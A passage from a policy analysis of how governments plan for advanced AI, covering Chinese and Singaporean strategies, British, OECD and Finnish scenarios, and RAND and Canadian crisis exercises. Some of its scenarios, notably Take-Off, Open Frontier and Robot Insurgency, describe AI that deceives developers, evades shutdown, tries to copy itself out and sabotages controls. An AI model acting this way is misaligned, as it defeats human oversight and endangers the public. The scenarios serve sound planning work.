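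Singapore has revised its AI strategy faster as the technology has sped up. It published the first strategy in 2019, the second in December 2023 and the update two and a half years later. China has a formal procedure for amending its five-year plan, but the State Council can act sooner by issuing another document. It released AI Plus before the five-year plan was ready, and an employment plan three months after the five-year plan came out. Because AI can change a great deal in a year, this ability to add policies quickly is probably more useful than the mid-term evaluation.

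The coordination argument is a good defence of adoption targets, but it is less convincing for policies whose benefits take decades to appear. China's planners want to raise gross enrolment in higher education to 65 per cent and add more than 100,000 undergraduate places at leading universities. Someone who starts a degree in 2030 will be working into the 2070s. By funding these places, the government is implicitly predicting that graduates will still be worth training, whether or not it publishes a forecast of what AI will do.

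Coordination also spreads mistakes. Chongqing's officials repeated the national figure instead of estimating for themselves how much AI their city could use. They might have arrived at 60 per cent, and Beijing would have learnt something from the difference. China's planners know the danger from other industries. They want to avoid "overly future-oriented construction" and are improving their monitoring of industrial capacity to curb destructive competition. Those checks are useful against building too many computing centres, but they would not detect whether the government had trained too many people for an occupation such as accounting.

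### What an adoption target leaves out

#### Jobs

The most common criticism is that a government can meet its adoption target and still be unprepared for the job losses that follow. Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, made a version of this criticism when the five-year plan went to parliament, saying in Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* that spreading AI appeared to be a higher priority than acting in advance on displacement, though the government had left itself room to respond later. In response to concerns about employment, the human resources minister, Wang Xiaoping, said China would "actively leverage" AI to create jobs.

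In January 2026 China's labour ministry said it would issue an official document on AI and employment, according to the Hunan provincial government's *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The five-year plan provided for a survey of AI's effects on employment, retraining, and help for people changing jobs. In June the State Council published a separate employment plan running to 2030, which requires monitoring of how AI creates and destroys jobs. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs* describes this requirement as a political hedge.

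Monitoring is an improvement because the five-year plan's 20 main indicators include nothing on jobs lost to AI, and the overall unemployment rate can stay steady while one occupation collapses. The plan's wording also shows that officials take the danger seriously. Reuters' *China issues five year employment plan vows to keep job market stable* notes that they pledge to prevent large-scale unemployment. They intend to steady employment in textiles, construction and other labour-intensive sectors and expand it in services such as elderly care.

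The remedies are on a smaller scale. According to the World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace*, they include a skills programme for a million young people and about a million internships. Caixin Global's *China's New Jobs Plan Zeros In on AI, Youth Employment* (2026) reports that the planners see the main problem as a widening mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs. Training is a reasonable response to a mismatch, but it helps much less if employers need fewer people, because there may be too few vacancies for the workers who are trained.

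China's planners have one policy that would help in both cases. They want more people to have unemployment insurance and are trying to bring gig workers into the social security system. Workers who lose their jobs to AI need an income whether they find another job in three months or never do. The five-year plan presents this as ordinary social policy, but it may prepare workers for transformative AI better than the internships do.

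Singapore's safeguards also lean towards training. The government is merging its agencies for skills and employment to react faster, and a council of officials, unions and employers will provide extra support for workers most at risk. The programme for workers outside technology begins with accountants and lawyers. This makes sense if AI makes good accountants more productive, but if agents soon do most of the accounting, the systems these workers learned to use will replace them, and they will need a different kind of help.

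#### Dependence on foreign models

China and Singapore differ most in how they treat dependence on foreign technology. China's planners want an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software, so they treat the supply of chips and models as a matter of security as well as growth. Building such a system is expensive, and most countries could not attempt it.

Singapore accepts dependence on foreign companies and expertise, and tries to manage it. Amazon's cloud business plans to invest S$23.5 billion there by 2028 and Microsoft S$7 billion by 2029, while the government has committed just over S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030. The government worked with OpenAI to build a chatbot that directs citizens to public services. *Using artificial intelligence to build a world-leading science and research ecosystem* (Forbes, Brimble and Bin Zaid, 2026) adds that talent shortages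 remain acute despite years of training and that the country still relies heavily on foreign expertise.

Officials can partly reduce their reliance on foreign AI with SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages that a national research programme developed with Google, Alibaba and others. Companies and public bodies have used it in more than 60 deployments. It handles the region's languages better, and working with both American and Chinese firms reduces the risk of depending on one supplier. But SEA-LION draws on Google's models, so it would be a poor substitute if the strongest foreign systems became unavailable.

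Dependence on foreign AI also affects who gains from it. In the American debt scenarios, the government collected less revenue when the new income went to owners of capital. If many of those owners are abroad, a country that rents its AI may collect even less. Singapore's planners expect local firms to earn enough from using AI to make up for this. They could well be right as long as AI needs a lot of local adaptation, as it does in hospitals and ports. Local firms would have less to sell if a foreign model could adapt itself.

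#### Loss of control

Both governments have given safety some attention. In AI Plus, China's State Council names opaque models, hallucinations (false answers presented as fact) and algorithmic bias as risks, and requires better monitoring, warning and emergency response. The five-year plan extends this to managing risk throughout an AI system's life and strengthens the existing rules on registering algorithms and assessing their security. Most of the named risks are those of an unreliable product. Officials could use the same emergency powers against a capable system that escaped its operators' control, but the two documents' AI provisions don't describe such a case.

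In 2026 Singapore issued a governance framework for AI agents, which it describes as the first by any government. Its officials accept that autonomous systems in high-stakes settings need their own safeguards. Singapore has also hosted two international meetings on AI safety research, the first of which produced an agreed list of priorities. Singapore is a small country that doesn't train the most powerful models, so persuading those who do is a realistic way for it to influence the safety of those models.

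Its capacity to test AI is still small compared with its goals for adoption. By May 2026, independent firms had tested 30 AI applications for risks under one scheme, while the government wants 10,000 firms to build AI into their operations within three years. Much of the framework is voluntary, though the government is considering a general AI law and says it will legislate where necessary.

This gap is more serious because governments have more freedom to set conditions on AI before they reach their adoption targets than afterwards. A fault in an experimental agent does little harm, because its users can switch it off and go back to what they did before. Once ports, hospitals and tax offices have reorganised around agents, and the staff who knew the old procedures have left, switching the agents off would itself cause an emergency.

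## Setting rapid AI progress among several scenarios

China's and Singapore's planners each described one path. Foresight units write several, so that officials can test a plan for hospitals or universities against both rapid and disappointing AI progress. Britain, the OECD and Finland have each published such scenarios since the start of 2025. The British and OECD scenarios describe AI in detail but stop at 2030. The Finnish ones run to 2045 and contain very little about AGI.

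### How British officials chose five futures

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) grew out of an exercise for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The office, which works under the government's chief scientific adviser, consulted more than 70 experts and admitted that it might have missed some evidence because it worked quickly. Its new edition, *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), also explains how officials built the first one.

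They first chose five factors that are both very important to the future of AI and very uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each factor, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

Thirty-two scenarios are too many to use, and some of them are inconsistent. Officials narrowed them down with morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many interacting parts. The analyst takes the factors two at a time and asks which of their outcomes could occur together. Five factors make ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so the analyst makes 40 judgements. Rejecting one combination rules out eight of the 32 scenarios, because the other three factors could have taken any values. For example, an analyst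 might decide that people would not rely heavily on dangerously insecure AI, and so remove the eight scenarios with both features.

These tests left 13 combinations, and the experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

The choice of scenarios depends heavily on experts' judgements about which combinations are plausible. The 2026 edition notes that people tend to use AI less when they don't trust its security, yet its most extreme scenario combines very poor security with heavy use. Officials make this combination credible by describing an arms race between countries and an AI that conceals how dangerous it is. Another group of experts might have rejected the combination early on. The method is useful because it ensures that somebody has considered whether the parts of a scenario fit together, but it can't ensure that the five remaining scenarios are the futures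 that matter most.

For the new edition, officials mostly revised the old scenarios. They made job losses a separate factor from AI use, because a country can use AI heavily without many people losing work. This brought the number of factors to six. They also merged two scenarios about very advanced AI and added a more hopeful one. In 2023, they had deliberately left out any largely benign future. Each scenario now has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor, with a higher security score meaning safer AI. The scale covers the range officials consider plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026.

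| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Slight gain |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Considerable gain |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Boom |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Growth falls |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | Rapid, with gains mostly to owners of assets |

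### From Slow Burn to Take-Off

Of the five scenarios, Slow Burn is the closest to a fiscal baseline. Progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short. AI writes nearly all code but remains weak at open-ended work. It spreads at about the pace of electrification, the precedent Narayanan and Kapoor use. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy.

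In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones. This helps both small firms and criminals. Operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. Officials therefore think operators could lose control of AI even if progress slows and the systems are not superhuman.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios are the most useful pair for an economic planner. In both, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and could automate most of what a remote worker does. In Augmented Growth, several American companies compete, computing power is scarce, and law and custom keep people involved in most work. Firms mainly use AI to produce more, unemployment stays stable, and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s.

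In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate and an AI worker costs much less than a human one. Most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the workers replaced find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels. Consumers then spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought, and much of the profit goes abroad. The government collects less tax on wages and pays out more in benefits. AI of the same quality therefore produces a boom in one scenario and a slump in the other, depending on who owns it and how firms use it.

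Take-Off goes much further. From 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. AI companies have automated their own research, so each generation of AI helps to build a better one, and decades' worth of scientific discoveries are made within years. The leading American companies and their government control the strongest systems through a partnership. Close intelligence allies, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. China has nationalised its AI industry and is close behind, and both sides neglect safety to stay in the race.

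In this scenario, the leading AI system acquired goals of resisting human control and gaining influence during training, and its developers don't know. It deceives them well. Failures look like isolated incidents, repairs seem to work, and nobody can check its internal reasoning. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people under pressure to stay ahead dismiss the concern. The system now controls critical infrastructure and quietly sabotages work that might restrict it. Humans still approve the big decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they struggle to understand.

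In Take-Off, a scenario from the Government Office for Science, the British economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels. Luxury spending and heavy investment keep demand up even though millions of people have lost income. None of the Office for Budget Responsibility's scenarios has this combination of a country becoming much richer and income moving from workers to owners. Nobody has yet turned Take-Off into figures that a fiscal forecaster could use, but the Government Office for Science notes that more detailed economic analysis is under way elsewhere in government.

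In all five scenarios, the British government takes no new action on AI. Officials left policy out so that departments could test their own ideas against each scenario, much as fiscal bodies leave future tax changes out of a baseline. This makes the scenarios less realistic, and the Government Office for Science conceded in the first edition that it was implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. Officials give no likelihoods, which they treat as outside the project's scope. Any probability would also be hard to interpret, because a figure for the Take-Off scenario would apply to a country whose government had not responded to the events in it.

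Each scenario ends with a short outlook to 2040, a period officials regard as much more uncertain. After Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or nearly 3 per cent a year. After Take-Off, growth could be unprecedented, large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely, and an AI system seeking power could, in the most extreme case, threaten human existence. The outlooks don't cover how many people might be working in 2040 or what they might earn, which a pension planner would need to know.

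One drawback of having only five scenarios is that the highest capability score now appears only alongside the lowest security score. A 2023 scenario combined top capability with fairly good safety, but officials merged it into Take-Off. A department that tests its plans against just these five will not test them against a future in which extremely capable AI does as it is told. That future would still raise hard questions about jobs and taxes, which are easier to think about without hostile AI in the same scenario. Officials do encourage departments to write their own versions, and they expect the real future to mix elements of all five.

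### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on one of the British factors, AI capability. It is an OECD working paper, so it does not represent the official views of the organisation or its member countries. It draws on published research, past trends and interviews with nine specialists in computer science and robotics.

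They consider four trajectories plausible and give a precedent for each. Progress might stall, as airliner speeds did after 1960 at about 500 knots. It might slow, as the discovery of antibiotics did once researchers had found the easy ones. It might continue at the present rate, as progress in computer chips did when their power doubled about every two years for five decades. Or it might accelerate, as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020.

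Hobbs and colleagues make "capability" less vague by scoring each trajectory on nine indicators. The OECD had linked these to human abilities so that policymakers could judge what AI might do in education and at work. Level 5 is roughly human performance. In late 2024 the best AI systems were at level 2 or 3 on every indicator, and in the stalling trajectory they remain at those levels in 2030.

| | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
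|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Acting as a robot in natural surroundings | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Length of software task AI completes half the time | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |

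The scores are hypothetical, but they let a ministry look up the abilities that matter to it. An official who plans care home staffing would look at social interaction and object handling, which reach only level 3 even if progress continues. Someone who plans accountancy training would care more about problem solving, which reaches level 4 on the same trajectory.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants in which some abilities advance faster than others. In "Digital-Only AI", systems can do many professional tasks on a computer, but robots are no better than today's. In "Simple Robots", AI reasoning improves slowly while robots learn to cope with clutter, weather and changing light. The first variant would be better for a teenager considering work as an electrician, and for a government that has just expanded its apprenticeships.

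The bottom row of the table comes from a separate calculation. Researchers measure a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. The length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50 per cent success rate has been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, it would double about eight times between autumn 2025 and mid-2030, enough to go from two hours to more than 500. In the slowing trajectory, each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before. The first four would then take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, and the fifth would still be incomplete in mid-2030.

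In the accelerating trajectory, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. This can't hold for long, because an unlimited number of doublings would fit into 70 months, but over a few years it is a reasonable way to represent AI that speeds up AI research. The calculation also shows that modest changes in pace, which nobody could have detected in one year's data, lead to very different AI systems by 2030.

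By this measure, AI had already passed the stall scenario when the paper came out. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and assumed that a stall would leave AI at tasks of about four hours. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours for February 2026. Software is one of AI's strengths, so this doesn't rule out a stall in robotics or social skills. For office work, however, planners using the OECD scenarios now should probably treat "slows" as the low case.

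The British and OECD scenarios also define AGI differently. In the OECD paper, AGI is a variant of "Progress Accelerates" in which AI reaches level 5 on all nine indicators, including the two for physical skills. The standard version of that scenario doesn't meet this definition because its robots still lag behind people. The British glossary defines AGI as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks. By that definition, three of the five British scenarios arguably include AGI, although only Take-Off has AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything.

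British officials advise policymakers not to fixate on the AGI threshold, because AI could transform society well before reaching it. This is sensible, so searching a government's plans for the term "AGI" is a poor way to judge how seriously it takes the possibility of such a transformation.

### Finland's four worlds in 2045

Finland's scenarios cover almost everything that could affect the country. *Tulevaisuusselonteon 1. osa* (Valtioneuvosto, 2025) is the first part of the report on the future that the Finnish government gives parliament each term. Parliament asked civil servants to write this part without political direction. It also asked for scenarios in which international cooperation develops badly, reasoning that a government can prepare for such a future while working to prevent it.

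Officials from all the ministries began with 26 forces of change. They judged how uncertain and important each one was, and which ones most affected the others. This gave them 14 critical uncertainties, including the EU, Russia, migration, the world economy, values and technology. In workshops, experts then worked out four possible developments for each uncertainty by combining the possible answers to two questions. For Russia, they asked whether its imperial ambitions would succeed and whether power would rest on institutions or on a person. Russia democratises if its ambitions fail and its institutions grow strong, and it stays much as it is under Putin if its ambitions succeed under a personal ruler.

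The results fill a table of 14 rows, with four developments in each. Taking one development from every row gives 4 to the power of 14, or about 268 million, possible worlds. Morphological analysis takes much less work than checking each world, because an analyst compares developments two at a time. There are 91 pairs of rows and 16 combinations in each pair, so testing the whole table for consistency takes 1,456 judgements. Officials used this kind of test to find developments that fitted together and built four scenarios from them. The table below shows four of the 14 rows as columns.

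| World in 2045 | Technology | Russia | Security | Democracy and the rule of law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Techno-optimism | Democratising | A safe world | Strong, with high public trust |
| Tech giants | Techno-dynasties | Divided between regions | Uncertain | In the power of large companies |
| Blocs | Techno-struggle | Much as under Putin | For the few | Paralysed by vetoes |
| Fracturing | Techno-recession | Fascist | Existential insecurity | Authoritarian control |

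Technology is one of the 14 uncertainties, and it covers other inventions as well as AI. The annex describes four technological developments and includes AGI in only one, the techno-recession, where developers achieve AGI but then lose it because AI trains on its own output and decays. This mechanism is plausible, and Hobbs and colleagues also mention that the growing amount of AI-generated text on the internet could harm the training of future models.

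General AI also appears on the path to the world of cooperation. Between 2030 and 2034, countries agree on international rules for AI through the United Nations, and developers make a big leap in general AI, which the scenario covers in one short sentence. By 2045, AI has reached a high level of intelligence and decision-making, and many developed countries have moved to a four-day working week.

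Otherwise the labour market in this scenario is surprisingly familiar. Finnish employment grows substantially, and officials warn that the country will waste its potential if it loses the competition for skilled workers. They could be right, since people and advanced AI might complement each other for a long time. But they don't explain why employers would still be short of skilled people in 2045 after a leap in general AI in the early 2030s. They seem to have added the leap to the path without working out its consequences for the rest of the scenario.

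The table's design makes this harder to fix, because each development belongs to exactly one world. When technology changes, everything else changes with it. Ministers get four sharply different worlds to argue about, but they can't use the table to ask what very capable AI would do to Finnish schools or tax revenue if Russia, the EU and the climate turned out roughly as expected.

Wild cards could fill some of this gap. Finnish officials provide a collection of them, and readers can add one to a scenario to see what it disrupts. The Finnish government (Valtioneuvosto) acknowledges that it still needs to get better at dealing with wild cards, disruptions and "black swans" (shocks that almost nobody expects).

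Parliament's Committee for the Future responded to the report in 2026. Experts noted that the scenarios lacked probabilities and that radical technology and wild cards were only weakly integrated. Integration matters because every ministry had to identify risks, opportunities and preparations for each of the four scenarios. If a technological shock appears only in a separate list, a ministry can much more easily read about it and do nothing.

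### The years after 2030

A Finnish student who starts university in 2030 will be in mid-career in 2045. Officials planning her course can consult detailed AI scenarios that end in 2030, or a scenario for 2045 in which AI has hardly changed the demand for graduates, but neither helps them much.

The gap is understandable. Technical details date so quickly that the British officials decided to describe broad outcomes for 2030 instead of particular advances in models. Describing 2045 in the same detail would involve a lot of guesswork. The Finnish team had to write a report that the defence, environment and education ministries could all use, and one dominated by AI would not have served them well.

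Even so, governments could close much of the gap with material they already have. Hobbs and colleagues point out that their trajectories could unfold on other timescales. Some of the experts they interviewed expected fairly slow progress to 2030 but thought AI would reach the level of "Progress Accelerates" in a later decade. A planner can therefore move that trajectory to 2038. The Finnish table is modular, so officials can replace the technology row without rewriting the other 13. Combining three levels of AI progress with each of the four worlds would give 12 combinations, about as many as the British still had in 2023 before their experts voted.

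As a step in this direction, Britain's health department adapted the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios to health and social care, extended them further into the future, and tested the results in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The central scenarios include no equivalent work for the government as a whole.

### What scenarios are good for

The best argument for scenarios is that they can show where a plan would fail without anyone having to agree on what will happen. A hypothetical programme that retrains office workers whose jobs AI has taken would work reasonably well in Slow Burn, where few people lose their jobs and most of their skills still have some value. In Transformation Economy, half of its graduates might find no work, and most new jobs need manual skill or human contact. In Take-Off, teaching people to do cognitive work alongside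 AI would be largely pointless. An official who works through these cases learns that, however likely Take-Off is, the programme needs a source of income for people who never find another job, and perhaps courses in care work or construction.

Scenarios also make it easier to discuss unwelcome futures. A finance minister could hardly publish a forecast that AI will cause recession-level unemployment, because markets and voters would react, but the minister can ask officials to prepare for that scenario. For a government, being able to discuss such futures may matter more than any gain in accuracy.

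Scenarios can also help identify actions that would be useful in every future, though the results so far are modest. The Government Office for Science drew three areas for low-regret action from its first five scenarios: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely, and working more closely with other countries. These are reasonable aims, but few officials would have opposed them before reading the scenarios. Policies that suit every future tend to be already popular. For harder decisions, such as how many doctors to train, the right choice differs between scenarios.

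### The objection to equal billing

Critics object that scenarios of equal length look equally likely. A reader who sees five futures side by side may give each a one-in-five chance, or may just remember the most frightening one. When researchers showed the first British scenarios to members of the public, participants found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits. A very vivid scenario, such as Take-Off, can also seem more probable than it is.

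Presenting all five scenarios as equals also leaves out information that ministers need when deciding what to fund. Suppose it costs £1 billion to set up a standby scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI, and having it ready would save £20 billion in Transformation Economy and nothing in the other four scenarios. The scheme is worth setting up if Transformation Economy has a better than 5 per cent chance. A minister who assumes that all five scenarios are equally likely will set it up, but one who thinks officials included Transformation Economy for completeness may not. Ministers only need to know whether the probability is above or below 5 per cent, but they can't learn this from the scenarios.

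Defenders reply that nobody knows enough to supply such numbers. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted disagreed widely and had little confidence in their own predictions. A published figure could also do harm. If officials gave Take-Off a 3 per cent chance, many departments would ignore the scenario, even though a 3 per cent chance of losing control of critical infrastructure would be intolerable in most other fields. Whether planners could produce useful probabilities is itself widely disputed.

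Even a report that gives no probabilities depends on judgments about which scenarios are likely enough to include. British officials decided which outcomes for 2030 were plausible and left out a plateau at roughly today's level, which Hobbs and colleagues included. The health department narrowed the range further by taking high AI capability as its baseline and dropping both slower scenarios, explaining that the strategic question was how the health system would use advanced AI. That choice may well be right, but it meant the exercise could not show what would happen to patients if the department trained fewer staff because it expected advanced AI, and the AI never became good enough.

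The OECD paper partly solves this problem. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to their four trajectories, but they report that the experts they asked expected a level of AI between "slows" and "continues". All the experts thought a wide range of outcomes plausible, and some included superintelligence in that range. A minister can learn from this that the middle trajectories have more support but that the others still deserve attention. British and Finnish officials could do the same with little effort, and a department that discards some of the scenarios could at least record how unlikely it thinks they are.

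## Preparing for AGI as the most urgent case

Some advisers would plan for AGI before slower and perhaps more likely kinds of AI progress. They argue that its arrival would determine whether the rest of a national plan still made sense, including decisions about the retirement age and the number of frigates. They also argue that a government that waited for proof would have too little time to prepare. Most work outside government, in think tanks and research institutes.

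In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, six researchers write that companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as plausible between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier, but does not claim that it is likely. This weaker claim is easier to defend, and it may be enough to justify preparing, since governments prepare for many events they don't expect.

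### The case put to Europe

Writing for the policy research institute RAND Europe and the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, Negele and colleagues reviewed forecasts and looked for anything that would stop progress before AI could match people at most economically useful cognitive work. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing about fivefold a year, and better algorithms had been halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these gains were equivalent to increasing computing power roughly fifteenfold each year.

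Several obstacles could slow progress towards AGI. Developers have already used most of the good text on the internet, though models can now learn from their own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. AI data centres could need 68 gigawatts of power by 2027, slightly more than Poland's generating capacity. Investors might lose patience. Negele and colleagues conclude that none of these obstacles makes AGI implausible in the near term. This shows only that progress could continue, and they accept that AGI may need several conceptual breakthroughs, which could take much longer.

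The first consequence they describe is economic growth. The supply of workers limits an economy today, and machines that could do all human work more cheaply would remove that limit. Countries with AGI might then outgrow the others and decide who else could use it. They might also gain a military advantage if automated research produced new weapons faster than rivals could adapt. The report treats both effects as uncertain. Weapons that suddenly shift the balance of power have been rare, and forecasts of AI's economic effect vary widely. Acemoglu's forecast is that AI will add 1.1 to 1.6 per cent to GDP over ten years, while the highest forecasts are for growth of well over 10 per cent a year.

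Some of the danger would exist even if AGI never arrived. A government that believed a rival was about to build it might cut short its own safety testing, sabotage the rival's data centres or, in an extreme case, start a preventive war. Planners who think AGI is decades away therefore still have to consider what Washington and Beijing might do if they think it is close.

Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe is not ready. The EU AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, started with a budget of €46 million, less than half of what Britain gave its AI Security Institute. The office has no mandate for defence or national security, and Germany has no equivalent of the British institute. In late 2025 the best European models were 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones, and the EU had about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Responsibility for the EU's AI programmes is split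 among several departments and the member states, and measures that affect taxes or the budget can still require unanimity.

To remedy this, they want the President of the European Commission to request an "AGI Preparedness Report" from someone with technical credibility and high political standing, who would have a small team of experts and about six months to write it. The EU already publishes a Strategic Foresight Report that looks 10 to 20 years ahead. The new report would be narrower and more practical, setting out the trade-offs and who should do what by when.

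Negele and colleagues call for a report even though time is short because they think mistakes would be very expensive. They warn that hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres could be wasted if the technology changed direction, and that Europe might not get many chances to correct its course. But their model, Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, has taken effect slowly. After a year, the EU and its members had fully implemented 43 of its 383 recommendations. At that pace the whole list would take almost nine years, and an AGI report delivered in 2027 would take full effect around 2036, more than halfway through the period in which its proponents think AGI could plausibly arrive.

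### Rehearsing an AGI crisis

RAND researchers expect the US government to deal with AGI mainly by responding to crises rather than by making policy in advance. They therefore rehearse crises in a series of games called Infinite Potential.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of the games. Ten to 16 players meet for two hours, without preparation, and face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. In some games they play the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Players hear a briefing and discuss what to recommend, then advise again after an update in which the crisis has usually worsened. Notetakers record what the players needed to know, which capabilities they lacked, and which plans they wished already existed.

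*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma et al., RAND, November 2026) presents the latest results, which are about the economy. It draws on 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. One scenario was an economic crisis, and the other centred on business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers fast enough to overwhelm existing safety nets. The researchers conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. By comparison, the harshest of the American debt scenarios removes 6 per cent of workers over 30 years, which would give officials much more time to respond.

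Governments would also lack direct control over much of what they needed to change. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five RAND exercises, points out that private firms do most of the advanced research and deployment. It examines how business and civil society could make up for some of the gaps in government action.

The Robot Insurgency game, which RAND ran four times in 2025, shows in detail what players found missing. It opens after a cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

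Players wanted to shut down the infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, and they would have needed help from the companies that made and operated them, some of which were abroad. They had no detailed list of infrastructure to disconnect, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors instead. They also didn't know of any plan for such an attack.

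They recommended that the government prepare one. They also wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a team that could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI system, probably with help from AI companies. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and vehicles, though others raised concerns about security and civil rights.

Games like these are a good way to find missing preparations. A player who tries to stop one make of delivery robot soon finds that nobody in the room knows how many are in use or who could switch them off. Running many games also helps, because a worry that comes up in nearly all of 26 games is unlikely to be peculiar to one group.

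But the games can't show how likely a crisis is, because RAND's staff invented it. They are also weak evidence about which responses would work, because the staff write the scenario beforehand and players never see the real effects of their advice. The games are also set in the near future, and RAND tells players to assume that today's vulnerabilities remain, which makes them more likely to find today's tools inadequate.

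The results also depend on who plays. Across the four Robot Insurgency games, current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. In another game, Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year while an American company claims to have it already. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Players with other views on those two points might have given different advice.

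### Planning for superintelligence

In March 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight unit, led two of the discussion groups.

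*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the five futures for 2030 that the workshop considered. In one, AI stalls near its present level and becomes easier to control, and the main danger is misuse. In another, AI advances enough to transform the economy but falls short of AGI, and the main danger is that people gradually lose their role in decisions. The other three involve superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at most or all cognitive tasks. Several rivals control it in one, a single power in another, and nobody in the third. The organisers chose futures that would reveal neglected risks, so the number involving superintelligence does not indicate how likely it is.

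The workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for the full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota report that participants also recommended that governments create checks to stop a political leader, a military leader or a faction inside a company from taking control of powerful AI. Participants also said governments should prevent anyone from developing AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable.

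*AI 2040* describes how governments might impose such a delay. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. In the meantime, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately accept that they could destroy one another's AI computing power. The researchers recommend this plan rather than forecast that governments will adopt it, though they do predict what would follow if governments did. They argue that describing year by year how a plan succeeds exposes weaknesses that a list of policies can hide.

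China's planners also work backwards, from goals for 2035, but they can direct most of the people who have to carry out the plan. Plan A depends on two rival governments keeping an agreement for 11 years, and a country such as Finland or Singapore could do little to bring that about. The story might still help such a country work out what it would want from the agreement.

Treating AGI as urgent doesn't settle what to do about it. The AI Futures Project wants to slow the leaders down. Negele and colleagues leave open whether Europe should build leading models of its own or support a global pause. A government that spent heavily on catching up could make a pause harder to negotiate by adding another competitor to the race.

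No government commissioned the European study, the RAND games or *AI 2040*. RAND paid for its games with its own income and donations. Donors to the Robot Insurgency games included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long funded work on AI risk, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. Serving American officials played in those games. Canada had a larger part in the CIGI workshop, but its report does not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations. The European Commission, Washington and Ottawa are not known to have formally replied to any of this work, whereas the British Treasury must respond to the Office for Budget Responsibility's reports on fiscal risk.

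### If AGI comes late

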